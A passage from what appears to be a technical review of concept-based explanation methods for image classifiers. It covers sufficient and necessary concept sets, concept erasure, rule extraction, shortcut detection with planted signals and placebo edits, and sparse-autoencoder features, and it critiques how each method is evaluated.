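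The ranking also depends on how finely people divide objects into concepts. In the fish pictures, individual parts of the shark had a V of about 0.65 or less, below the background concepts at 0.74. When Balayn and colleagues merged the parts into a single concept, "shark", its V was 0.83. Someone who saw only the detailed list might have concluded that the network relied more on the sea than on the shark.

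Using more pictures doesn't fix any of this. With 300 pictures, SECA recovered nearly all the concepts that had a V above 0.2 in a separate set of 400, and for V above 0.4, 100 pictures were enough. This shows that the associations are stable and that an analyst can find them from a few hundred pictures, but the classifier still may not use them.

### Enough for a prediction, or needed for it

Saying that a class "relies on a cross and a light" could mean that the two together are enough for the prediction, or that the prediction would change without them. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, by Canizales and colleagues, defines both. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction the same when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction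 when all other concepts are kept. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would meet the definition on its own.

If a classifier accepts faces with either a hat or eyeglasses, then a face with both has two abductive explanations, {hat} and {eyeglasses}. Its only contrastive explanation is {hat, eyeglasses}, because changing the prediction requires erasing both. If the classifier instead requires both, {hat, eyeglasses} is the only abductive explanation, and {hat} and {eyeglasses} are each contrastive explanations. A list of important attributes would contain hats and eyeglasses in both cases.

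Strictly, a set of concepts is enough only if the prediction stays the same whichever of the other concepts are erased. With 300 concepts and a set of 10, that means checking $2^{290}$ combinations. The method avoids this by assuming monotonicity: restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. If the prediction stays the same with all the other concepts erased, it must then also stay the same with any of them restored, so the classifier needs to run only once.

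The classifier that accepts a hat or eyeglasses but not both violates this assumption. It rejects a face with both, and it would also reject the face with both erased. The quick check would therefore conclude that the rejection depends on neither, although restoring just the hat would lead to acceptance. (The experiments would have left this face out, because they used only pictures for which erasing every concept changes the prediction.)

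Canizales and colleagues tested how often the assumption holds by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time, to the most common abductive explanations. For satellite pictures of lakes that a network mistook for pasture, the prediction stayed the same 99% of the time. For rivers mistaken for crops, it stayed the same only 53% of the time, so those sets are hardly sufficient. For contrastive explanations, the researchers prove that the quick check gives the right sets even without monotonicity, because if erasing part of a set already changes the prediction, that part is the explanation.

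### Erasing a concept inside the network

Concept erasure changes an image's activations without changing its pixels. Canizales and colleagues use CLIP to get a vector for each word in a list of 150 to 300 words. They translate the classifier's activations into CLIP's space, remove the concept there, translate the result back, and run the last part of the classifier on it to get a prediction.

One of their three erasure methods looks for the activations $r$ closest to the original $z$ that have no component along the erased concepts and an unchanged component along the rest:

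$$\min_r \lVert r - z\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad c_j\cdot r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if concept } j \text{ is erased,}\\ c_j\cdot z & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Erasing one concept while keeping the component along another fixed can distort the activations when the two concepts have similar vectors. Suppose "hat" is $(1, 0)$, "cap" is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the activations are $(1, 1)$. Erasing "hat" makes the first number 0, so the second has to rise from 1 to about 2.33 to keep the component along "cap" at 1.4. The classifier is then given activations that a real picture might never produce.

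The other two methods, SpLiCE and LEACE, come from earlier research. SpLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concepts and drops the ones to be erased. LEACE changes the activations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept. The choice matters a great deal for contrastive explanations. This table gives the most common one for correctly classified pictures of three classes in RIVAL10, with the share of pictures it applies to:

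| | Closest activations | SpLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (ResNet18) | "drive" and five others, 19% | "civic", 47% | "wheel" and "barrier", 89% |
| Deer (CLIP) | "wildlife", "hunting", "rack" and "forest", 24% | "goat", 41% | "hunting", 58% |
| Frogs (CLIP) | "reptile" and five others, 10% | "reptile", 99% | "insect" and "monarch", 78% |

The first method probably needs larger sets because it preserves all the other concepts, including those closely related to the erased one. But an auditor who asks what the classifier needs to recognise a frog would get three different answers.

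Erasure can also fail to remove the concept. To check, the researchers trained a separate detector for wheels, which should output about 1 for activations that contain wheels and 0 for those that don't. On pictures with wheels, it output 0.92. After they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and translated the result back, it still output 0.79. Erasing "ears" instead lowered the output to 0.84.

### Counting over a class

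Each of these explanations concerns a single picture. To answer a global question, Canizales and colleagues count how many pictures of a class each explanation applies to. They do the same for particular mistakes, such as trucks that a network misclassified. In most cases, ten or fewer explanations covered every picture. This is less impressive given how many explanations a picture can have, since one search found an average of 548 abductive explanations for each picture of a car.

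Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025) define a global explanation more strictly, as the minimal conditions that any input must meet for the classifier to assign it to the class. For an image classifier, a count over photographs is easier to get, but it applies only to similar photographs.

Some of the most common abductive explanations are plausible. For RIVAL10, with the first erasure method, "taxi" was enough for 86% of cars in a ResNet18, and "reptile" was enough for 94% of frogs in CLIP. Others are hard to believe, especially for EuroSAT, a set of satellite pictures of ten kinds of land. For a VGG19, an older convolutional network, "modest" was enough for 96% of pictures of annual crops, "memorial" for 90%, "jacket" for 88% and "ghost" for 86%.

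Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as a sign that a classifier relies on spurious features. For "ghost" and farmland, it is more likely that the word's vector happens to point partly in the same direction as the class. They acknowledge that a poor translation into CLIP's space might explain VGG19's odd results. Repeating the count with vectors for random strings of letters would show how often a meaningless concept is counted as sufficient.

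In their most informative experiment, the researchers used an image generator to remove the concepts named in contrastive explanations from the photographs, such as "sea" and "freight" for ships, or "driver" and "parking" for cars. If the classifier needed those concepts, it should have failed on the edited pictures, but it still classified 96% of them correctly across four classes. The supposedly removed concepts were still present in the activations, and the researchers suggest that the network infers them from the rest of the picture.

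A contrastive explanation can thus be wrong about the photograph even when it is correct about the network's activations. The edited pictures show that the classifier would mostly still recognise ships on dry land.

### Rules from blurred pictures

Other methods find sets that are enough by changing the picture itself. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, keep some of the labelled objects sharp and blur everything else. If $x_S$ is the picture with only the objects in $S$ left sharp, the set is enough for class $k$ when

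$$f_k(x_S) \ge 0.95\, f_k(x).$$

The search starts from a fully blurred picture and adds one object at a time, continuing only with the most promising sets. It then drops any set that still works with fewer objects.

To explain a whole class, the method builds a short list of sets that together cover every picture. It picks the set that is enough for the most pictures, removes those pictures, and repeats. Suppose there are 100 bedroom pictures and a bed is enough in 60 of them. A wall and a lamp together are enough in 50, but 35 of those are already covered, which leaves 15. A window and a curtain together are enough in 30, but 20 of those are new, so they come second on the list. A set's place on the list and the share of pictures shown beside it therefore depend on the sets before it, and don't measure how many pictures it is enough for.

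The rule "bed" is also weaker than it seems. Blurring preserves the broad colours and layout of a room, so the test shows only that a sharp bed in a blurred bedroom is enough, and a bed in a field might not be. The condition also covers only the score for "bedroom", so another class could in principle score higher.

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, apply the same idea to parts of objects, such as a bird's head and wings, with a threshold of 90%. For two of their datasets, people label the parts in 15% of the pictures, and software transfers the labels to the rest. In a test on 158 classes, the software labelled 84% of the segments correctly. They warn that the same rule can hold for several classes, since a head and a wing may be enough for many birds. Vasu and colleagues address this by also building a single ordered list of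 rules for all classes, in which the first matching rule decides the class.

Rathore and Tadepalli also tried rules about how parts are arranged, such as a head above a body. They removed the rules that mentioned the background because they didn't consider those rules meaningful, and the remaining rules covered fewer pictures. An auditor would want to see the background rules, because they may show where the classifier relies on the wrong thing.

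*Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the units in a network's last layer and uses causal tests to connect each unit to a visual concept.

### Asking the rules a question

Lists like these can run to thousands of rules for a large classifier, and few people would read them. GLARE, by Vasu and Mangannavar, lets people ask about them in ordinary language. Its database holds the sets that Vasu and colleagues' method found for a VGG19 classifier on scenes from ADE20k. A language model turns a question such as "What percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall?" into a database query based on one of 24 templates. The database returns the numbers, and another language model puts them into a sentence.

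Vasu and Mangannavar trained the first model on 50,000 artificial questions and tested it on 500 new ones. With a medium-sized model, 95.2% of the queries returned the same result as the correct query. This score measures how often GLARE turns questions into the right queries. It would be the same even if every rule in the database were wrong, because the test compares two queries on the same data.

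GLARE also did worse on combinations of objects than its average suggests. It was right on only 49% of the 35 questions in that category, although it was right on all ten questions about the share of pictures with two given objects. On questions with unfamiliar wording or new types of query, it was right 35% of the time overall. It correctly answered one of nine questions about having exactly one of two objects, and none of seven with a double negative.

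In nearly all these cases, GLARE still produced a query that ran, often by falling back on the closest template it had. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation. This may be worse for auditors than an error message, because they get a fluent answer, with statistics and example pictures, to a question they didn't ask. They should at least read the query, or ask how many pictures a percentage is based on. In the paper's example, GLARE reports that sculptures in living rooms appear with walls 80% of the time, which is 12 pictures out of 15.

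The GLARE paper's evidence on whether the rules themselves are right is hard to interpret, because it reports a "Fidelity−" of 0.992 and a "Fidelity+" of 0.113 without defining either. In research on graph networks, where these names are common, Fidelity− is how much the output falls when one keeps only the explanation, and Fidelity+ is how much it falls when one removes it. But a fall of 0.992 makes no sense for sets chosen because they preserve 95% of the score. Here, Fidelity− is more likely to be the share of pictures that keep their predicted class when only the set is sharp. The reported standard deviation of 0.090 supports this reading, since it is what a yes-or-no measure with that average would have.

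If Fidelity+ has its usual meaning, blurring the objects in a set barely lowers the output, so the objects are enough for the prediction but seldom needed. This is plausible because a picture often has several sets that are enough. For example, a bedroom without its bed may still have a window and a curtain. But if Fidelity+ is the share of predictions that stay the same after the blurring, nearly nine in ten predictions change, and the objects usually are needed. The two readings give opposite answers to one of GLARE's example questions, which features are necessary for "bedroom".

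An analyst can test how a class relies on a particular pair of objects by making four versions of each picture, along with the usual control for the editing. Suppose that, out of 100 ambulances with a cross and a flashing light, the classifier recognises 96 as they are, 94 without the cross, 93 without the light and 40 without either. It relies on having at least one of the two, and it makes little difference which. Removing only one at a time would not have shown this reliance. If the counts were 96, 45, 42 and 40 instead, the classifier would rely on having both together.

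## Does the classifier use a shortcut nobody has named

Someone has to suspect that a classifier uses a cross or a yellow breast before they can test for it, and the engineer who receives the knee-arthritis classifier doesn't suspect the hospital tag. Adebayo and colleagues planted similar shortcuts in classifiers and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who didn't know what to look for.

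### Three planted signals

They used three tasks: sorting hand X-rays into five stages of growth, grading knee X-rays for arthritis, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. In one version, all the X-rays in the pre-puberty group had an "MGH" tag.

The spurious score shows whether a network learned the shortcut. If $x$ is a picture without the signal, $x^{+}$ is the same picture with the signal added, and $j$ is the class linked to the signal, the score is

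$$P\big(\hat y(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. Suppose a network puts 400 untagged X-rays in the other four groups, and 360 of them move to "pre-puberty" when someone adds the tag. The score is 0.90, so the network counts as affected (above 0.85). Networks between this limit and the one for normal networks (0.1) belong to neither group, so the results don't cover classifiers that rely only partly on a shortcut, which are probably common in practice.

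Anyone who knows the signal can compute this score by editing pictures and hardly needs an explanation, so explanations would be most valuable when the signal is unknown. The detection measure is the similarity to an explanation that marks only the signal, and the false alarm measure is the similarity between the affected and normal networks' explanations. Both use pictures that contain the signal. A third measure, cause for concern, compares the two networks' explanations of ordinary pictures, which are all an engineer has if she doesn't know about the signal. If these explanations are very similar, nothing would look wrong to her.

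### Saliency maps and TCAV on the same networks

For saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range over four saliency methods:

| | Hands, tag | Dogs, tag | Hands, blur | Dogs, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.13–0.21 | 0.29–0.35 |
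| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.33–0.71 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.47–0.73 |

The maps mark the tag when the network relies on it, but they often mark it when the network doesn't, so an engineer would learn very little from seeing it marked. For dogs, the simplest method's maps of the normal network were closer to the ideal "only the tag" map (0.76) than its maps of the affected network were (0.71).

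The low cause-for-concern values mean that the two networks' maps of ordinary pictures differ, but this difference may not help an engineer detect a shortcut. Two normal networks trained from different starting points might produce maps that differ as much, and the engineer has only one network to look at.

The researchers ran TCAV on the hand X-rays and the dog images. For the hands, the ordinary concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they compared only the ordinary concepts, the scores of affected and normal networks did not differ significantly.

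They also conclude that TCAV raises few false alarms, because it didn't indicate that normal networks relied on the signals. I'm less sure about this. They define a false alarm as a similarity between the two networks, yet they count their reported lack of a significant difference in TCAV's favour, so the test presumably compared something else. The normal networks also presumably never saw the tag in training, so nothing linked it to a class. When the training data did link an irrelevant feature to a class, as with Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars, TCAV raised a clear false alarm.

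### What 200 people decided

About half of the 200 people who rated the dog-breed classifiers had trained a machine learning model before. These are the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not" recommended for deployment) to 5 ("definitely"), for people who had and hadn't been told about possible spurious signals:

| | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Affected, not told | Affected, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
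| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last row is for a method that shows the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction.

Among people warned about possible signals, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the affected classifier, with a median of 2 compared with 4 for those who saw no explanation. The original TCAV paper lacked this kind of evidence. But the warning also seems to have made people more suspicious of the normal classifier. Among those who saw TCAV scores, it lowered that classifier's median from 4 to 3, only one point above the affected classifier's.

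No method led people who hadn't been told about the signals to conclusively reject the affected classifier. All three explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. For the training pictures, this drop means little because the normal classifier also got a 3.

### Why a list of concepts can't rule out a shortcut

TCAV scores the ordinary concepts the same in normal and affected networks because it counts only the sign of a concept's effect, not its size. Suppose a layer has one unit for immature wrist bones, $w$, and one for the tag, $t$. A normal network computes the pre-puberty score as $w$, and an affected one computes it as $0.1w + 5t$. A step along the wrist vector raises the score by 1 in the normal network and by 0.1 in the affected one. Both effects are positive, so the wrist concept gets the maximum TCAV score of 1.0 in both networks. A method that measures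 size would show 0.1 for the affected network, but the engineer wouldn't know that it should be 1.

We can sometimes tell that a list of concepts is incomplete. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' scene classifiers, for example, the labelled objects reproduced fewer than half of the predictions. But even a list that reproduces every prediction doesn't rule out an unnamed shortcut. If all the pre-puberty X-rays have the tag and no others do, the wrist bones and the tag predict the class equally well. A weighted sum of bones could then reproduce every prediction of a network that responds only to the tag.

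More data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, notes that identifying shortcuts is impossible in general without outside information, because two causal explanations can fit the same training data but differ on which feature will still work elsewhere. *BiasEdit* (2026) reports that when the shortcut and the label match in every training picture, earlier methods for removing shortcuts were often less accurate than random guessing on pictures where the two don't match.

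So someone has to know that hospital tags have nothing to do with bone growth. Recent methods get much of this knowledge from language models, which can also suggest things to test that the engineer hasn't thought of.

### Words for the mistakes

A classifier that relies on water to recognise waterbirds will tend to fail on waterbirds in forests, so its errors can reveal the shortcut. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) introduced Bias-to-Text, which captions the misclassified pictures of a class, extracts the common words, and uses CLIP to check which words fit those pictures especially well. These words usually name the opposite of the shortcut, so "forest" would point to water. *LADDER* (2024), another language-based method, gives the example of a classifier for collapsed lungs that fails more often on patients without a chest tube. Doctors use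 the tube to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier can use its presence to predict the diagnosis.

The suggested words need checking. *Clarify* (2024) found that Bias-to-Text's keywords for ImageNet were often irrelevant or described very few pictures. One keyword for bakeries was "baby shower", which fitted 3 of 50 examples. Retraining with the keywords slightly lowered accuracy on the pictures they were meant to help, while retraining with descriptions written by people raised that accuracy from 21.1% to 28.7%. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that these methods usually rely on a separate language model for their explanations. Such a model can describe what the misclassified pictures have in common, but the classifier may have failed on them for another reason.

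In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) also start from the classifier's mistakes, but they rank the network's internal features. Their method recovered the background shortcut on Waterbirds much more clearly than the gender shortcut on CelebA.

All of these methods need the classifier to make mistakes. In one of Alavi's datasets, the held-out pictures came from the same locations as the training pictures, and the network made at most five mistakes per class. A classifier that relied on the hospital tag would also make few mistakes if the engineer tested it only on X-rays from that hospital.

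Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, avoid this problem by looking at how an image-text model ranks pictures. They caption a whole collection, have the model rank it for a query such as "person", and compare how often the captions of the top pictures mention each thing $e$:

$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e).$$

For one model, Asian women were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top pictures than in the whole collection of faces, and 16.8 points more common in a second collection. Of 15 such associations, 14 had the same direction in both, although some nearly disappeared. (Shirts went from 6.1 points to 0.4.)

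Captions that contain errors can still give the right direction for the difference. Suppose the captioning model mentions $e$ for a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. If these shares are the same in the top pictures and the rest, the expected difference is $(\alpha - \beta)$ times the true one, so its direction is right as long as $\alpha > \beta$. But the shares may differ. If the captions mention an ocean whenever there is a surfboard, and the top pictures contain more surfboards, oceans will seem over-represented too. Even a correct $\Delta$ only measures association, and someone would still have to edit the pictures to find out whether the ranking changes.

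### An agent that runs its own experiments

A language model can also do the editing. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that plans experiments on a classifier and writes the code to run them. It looks at the pictures with the highest scores for an object, lists attributes that might explain those scores, and generates or edits pictures to test each attribute.

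Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model describes ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low, and an image generator produces them. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA looks for the reason and starts another round. In one case, it had concluded that a classifier gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings, then found that the highest scores went to pictures of children playing with the bear. SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

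Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with 18 kinds of planted reliance, such as a bus detector that scores red buses higher. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for the attribute and lowers the score if the attribute is absent. Unlike training on altered pictures, this method guarantees the reliance, but it also makes the reliance simpler than what a network would learn.

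SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores better as the rounds went on. When another language model compared descriptions with the true reliance, it chose SAIA's over those of three simpler methods 59–62% of the time for strong reliance, where 50% would mean no advantage. This comparison doesn't measure how often SAIA was right. The clearest detection rates come from ten extra models with two planted attributes each. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that needed both. Among the five that needed only one of the two, it found both in one model, one in another and neither in the remaining three.

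The researchers suggest that SAIA may stop searching once it has found one attribute, but that can't explain the three cases in which it found neither attribute. More likely, removing one attribute changes nothing while the other is present, as with the classifier that accepts either a hat or eyeglasses. For a detector that preferred benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA's answer was traditional park benches in natural settings.

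SAIA also examined ordinary models. It reported that YOLOv8, an object detector used for driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. In real photographs, pedestrians scored 0.49 on average with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. It also reported that CLIP recognises teachers more easily in classrooms, but in real photographs the scores were close, at 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without. Real photographs with and without a crosswalk also differ in other ways, so these comparisons support the reported reliance but do not prove it.

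All 130 benchmark models had a planted reliance, so nobody knows how often SAIA would report one in a normal model. It might do so often, because it is instructed to find biases and returns its best hypothesis even if none passes after ten rounds.

SAIA did less well on reliances that go against stereotypes, such as a tie detector's reliance on the wearer being a woman. Li and colleagues think the language model's biases may be responsible. This is a serious weakness in a search for unknown shortcuts, because a shortcut nobody has named may well be one nobody would expect. The benchmark also contains nothing like a hospital tag or a blurred background.

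### Edits need a placebo

Alavi did test for false alarms. His method, MD-PEEL, compares two sets of pictures for each class: up to 200 that the network got wrong or only just right, and the 500 training pictures it classified most confidently. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "a sea background", and drops those about the object itself. The method then removes the suspected feature from the confident pictures and adds it to the difficult ones. It counts a hypothesis as confirmed if these edits change the score more than slight changes in brightness or sharpness do.

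Alavi first used exact edits, which are possible when researchers have built the pictures from separate parts. The datasets were Waterbirds, a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut, and UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object both predict the type of car. The method confirmed every planted shortcut in all 11 runs. In one run, it found the watermark only after Alavi had retrained the network to ignore the background, so it is worth repeating a search after fixing a shortcut.

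The task was easier than a real audit, because the language model only had to match its hypotheses to a few edits Alavi had prepared. About 50–60% of the confirmed hypotheses matched a real shortcut under a strict scoring rule, and 61–67% did if plurals such as "watermarks" counted. Some of the others, such as "coastal scenes", were correct but didn't contain a word on the scoring list.

Alavi found the false alarms by trying placebo edits, which change the picture in the same way but leave the suspected shortcut intact, such as replacing one water background with another. The method "confirmed" 10 of 30 placebos. In the first round, it had also rejected none of the 89 hypotheses it could test. This happens because the confident pictures start with unusually high scores, which almost any large edit lowers, and the difficult pictures start with unusually low scores, which a large edit tends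 to raise.

When Alavi required each real edit to have a larger effect than a placebo, the false alarms disappeared and all 34 real first-round edits still passed. He chose this control after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new data. It resembles the control that Xiao and colleagues used for backgrounds, and any method that tests suggestions by editing pictures should probably include a similar control.

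Most auditors don't have exact edits and would need an image generator to make them. With generated edits, the method found the background on Waterbirds and UrbanCars but never found the watermark. In a separate trial, none of three editing methods could reliably add or remove a watermark. Among the edits that passed an automatic check, only 14–43% had changed the type of background. On CelebA, where a classifier of blond hair relies on gender, one of three runs kept the hypothesis "beard" and an irrelevant one about sports stadiums, and the other two kept nothing. In the first run, "a man" had passed the test, but a later check rejected it because 11 of 33 edits seemed to have changed the hair colour or the person.

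The test should measure changes in the score as well as in the predicted class. In a further experiment, Alavi trained networks on pictures with eight shortcuts at once. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the predicted class, because the other seven still supported it. Counting changed predictions revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, while measuring the score revealed all eight.

### After a search finds nothing

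A search can support the claim that a classifier uses a particular shortcut if the edits change only that shortcut and have a larger effect than a placebo, but it can't establish that the classifier has no shortcut. Suppose that 30 of 100 classifiers have a shortcut, and that a search finds half of these and raises no false alarms. Of the 85 classifiers that pass, 15 still have a shortcut. A search could find far fewer than half of the shortcuts that involve a blurred background or a faint watermark.

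The engineer with the knee classifier is more likely to find a shortcut if she adds candidates of her own, such as tags, borders and signs of the scanner type, to the language model's list and computes the spurious score for each. She should also test the classifier on X-rays from other hospitals. If its accuracy falls sharply there, it may be relying on something specific to the first hospital, even if nobody can yet say what. Patients and machines also differ between hospitals, so the fall doesn't prove that there is a shortcut, but it is a good reason to delay deployment and keep looking.

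## What can features found without labels tell

Most of the tests so far began with a candidate concept from an engineer, an annotator or a language model. Semantic-feature methods start from the network instead, so an engineer can use them without a list of concepts to test. To find out what an ImageNet classifier uses to recognise "basketball", she extracts features from the classifier, scores how much each one matters and names the important ones. She might conclude that "basketball" depends on jerseys, balls and floors.

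That sentence contains three claims: each feature affects the output, its name describes it, and the list leaves out nothing important. Any of these can be false while the others are true, and most evaluations test only one.

### Three ways to extract features

ACE extracts features by clustering. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) took 50 pictures of a class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture whole objects, parts and textures. They enlarged every segment to the size of a full picture, ran it through the network, and sorted the activations into 25 clusters. They kept the 40 segments nearest the centre of each cluster. For basketball, one cluster contained players' jerseys.

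ACE divides fifty pictures into 7,250 segments and keeps at most 1,000 of them. It also drops clusters that come from only a few pictures, so it would probably miss a shortcut that appears in a tenth of the class's pictures. Some of the remaining clusters mix unrelated things, though Ghorbani and colleagues never saw this among a class's top five. Others are near-duplicates. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts.

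Each segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows both a jersey and a floor. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, avoid this by describing each piece of a picture as a sum of concepts. They cut random crops from the pictures that the network assigns to the class, including the ones it gets wrong, and put the activations in a table $A$ with a row for each crop. They then look for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to $A$:

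$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^{T}\rVert_F^2 .$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop, such as 0.7 of "jersey" and 0.2 of "floor". Because no entry is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

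The solution is generally not unique. Suppose two crops have the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2). The concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit these perfectly and make each crop a mixture of the two. The concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2) fit equally well, but make each crop a pure example of one concept. The method also requires non-negative activations, which rules out most vision transformers.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers first used widely on language models, have no such restriction. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe the usual design. A small network turns the activations $e$ of one patch of a picture into a much longer list of features $z$, and then turns the features back into activations $\hat e$:

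$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes $\hat e$ close to $e$ while keeping most of the features at zero, for example by minimising

$$\lVert e - \hat e\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

A common alternative keeps only the $k$ largest features and sets the rest to zero. An autoencoder may have 16,384 features, of which 16 are active in any one patch. It learns them from all the classes together, so "basketball" and "volleyball" can share a jersey feature. CRAFT works on one class at a time. It finds a similar floor concept separately for each of these two classes and doesn't link them.

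The features depend on the training run. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) measured this by training autoencoders on the same data from different random starts, pairing the features of two runs as closely as possible, and averaging the similarity of the pairs. For DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, the average was about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical features. Results were much more stable when the paper built every feature from the centres of clusters in the data.

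*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) shows that this stability came from starting every run with the same cluster centres, which made the features identical before training began. With random starts on a language model, the remedied features converged more slowly than ordinary ones. An engineer who finds a jersey feature should therefore retrain the autoencoder from a different random start and check whether the feature comes back.

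### Whether a feature changes the output

ACE scores its clusters with TCAV, and by that score jerseys matter more than the ball for predicting "basketball". Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of 50 training pictures, which makes the result plausible. But TCAV counts only the direction of an influence, not its size, so the score is weak evidence that jerseys matter more than balls.

They also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. Basketball was one of the classes for which the segments seemed to be enough. This is better evidence because it measures the network's output. It shows that the segments together can produce the prediction without a normal layout, but it doesn't show what the jersey contributes on its own.

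CRAFT's score does measure size. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records how the class score $Y$ varies. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the variation that remains when only concept $i$ still varies. A concept that the score ignores gets 0. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with this order than with TCAV's.

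These removals happen inside the network, where suppressing a feature can have much less effect than altering the parts of the image where it is active. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested both changes on a classifier of aircraft types. Blurring the regions where selected features were active lowered the evidence for the class more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features themselves had much smaller effects and changed none of the final predictions, apparently because the classifier had other evidence from the same regions. Judging the features by the blurring test alone would therefore have overestimated their importance to the classifier.

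Some single features have a clear effect. ImageNet classifiers are known to use graffiti as a sign of a freight car. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced a vision transformer's "freight car" output for one picture back through its autoencoder features and found a graffiti feature. Switching that feature off reduced the classifier's reliance on graffiti in other pictures too, nearly as much as SpuFix, an existing method for correcting such faults.

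*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the search by looking for features that the network connects strongly to a class but that rarely appear with it in less biased data. The method found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier research had already identified both, so the method can recover known shortcuts, but two examples don't show how many shortcuts it misses or how often it flags features that aren't shortcuts.

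*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that suppressing selected features improved CLIP's results on CelebA, Waterbirds and pictures with a misleading word written on them. All three involve a known unwanted dependence, and the improvement shows that the features carried part of it. Because the researchers knew which dependence to look for, this is closer to validation than to exploration.

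A useful intervention should also leave other features unchanged. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes measuring this by dividing the change in the intended feature by the average change in all the others. If removing "jersey" lowers the jersey signal by 0.5 and moves other signals by 0.05 on average, the ratio is 10. A ratio near 1 means that the intervention changes the other features about as much, on average, as the intended one, so a fall in the basketball score would be weak evidence about the role of jerseys. Studies that switch off many features at once, such as *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), find large drops in accuracy, but they don't show what any one feature does.

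Tests of individual features give good evidence that some extracted features affect the output. The aircraft result is a reason not to assume the same of untested features.

### A name that fits the top ten pictures

A person or a model usually names a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's clusters in one word. On average, 56% of them chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These answers are compatible, but they would lead to different tests. An engineer who reads "face" would cover the face, while one who reads "person" would remove the whole person.

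People are also good at seeing that the pictures in a cluster belong together. Asked to find the one picture out of six that didn't fit, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labelled. But ACE had already discarded the pictures far from the centre of each cluster, so the test shows little about less typical examples.

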